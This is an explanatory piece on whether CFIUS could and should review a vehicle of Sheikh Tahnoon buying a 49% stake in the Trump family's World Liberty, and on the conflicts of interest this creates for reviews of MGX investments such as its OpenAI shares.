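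CFIUS very probably had the authority to review the deal on its reported terms. A 49% stake with two of five directors may amount to control. Even without control, a single board seat would be enough to allow a review if World Liberty holds sensitive personal data as the rules define it. Under its privacy policy, the company or its service providers may collect passport and driving licence numbers.

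It is less certain whether the parties had to file. The rule on large government stakes depends on who owns the investor, and it is unclear whether Sheikh Tahnoon's investment vehicle belongs to the state or to him. If filing was voluntary, the parties broke no rule by not filing.

The deal creates a conflict of interest in reviews of MGX's investments, because the president would decide a disputed case and a vehicle backed by MGX's chairman owns part of his family's business. Five senior Senate Democrats pointed to a further connection when they requested hearings in June. According to Senate Banking Democrats, an investment by MGX itself increased the value of the Trump family's stablecoin in circulation by almost $2 billion. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price, usually one dollar. Its issuer typically invests the money behind the coins and keeps the interest,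 so at 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

This conflict could matter even if Trump never interfered openly. CFIUS asked for a filing in only nine of the thousands of unreported deals it identified in 2025. If an official decided not to ask about MGX's OpenAI shares, there would be no announcement and probably no public record. The official might have a good legal reason, such as the stake being passive, or might not want to annoy the White House.

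Nine departments and offices are permanent voting members of CFIUS, and any of them can start a review if it has reason to think a deal raises security concerns. Blocking an inquiry would therefore require several agencies to cooperate or stay silent. This offers some protection against one biased official, but less against pressure from the president, who appoints the people who run all nine.

The known cases do not prove favouritism. Cerebras announced that it had resolved its issues with CFIUS about ten weeks after the World Liberty deal, but G42 had already given up its voting rights, which is an ordinary reason for CFIUS to ease its concerns. The administration supported MGX's stake in TikTok, but it also supported the stakes of two American investors. The fast-track programme would help frequent investors from Japan as well as from the UAE. Each decision has a reasonable explanation,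 but each also benefited a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon or a country he helps to govern.

Answers to Warren and Kim's questions would help show which of these explanations is right. A CFIUS review of the World Liberty purchase on the usual terms would be good evidence that the committee can handle the sheikh's investments independently. If CFIUS learned of the deal from a newspaper and then chose not to ask for a filing, Bessent would need to explain why a 49% stake with board seats deserved less attention than Prosperity7's part of a $25 million funding round.
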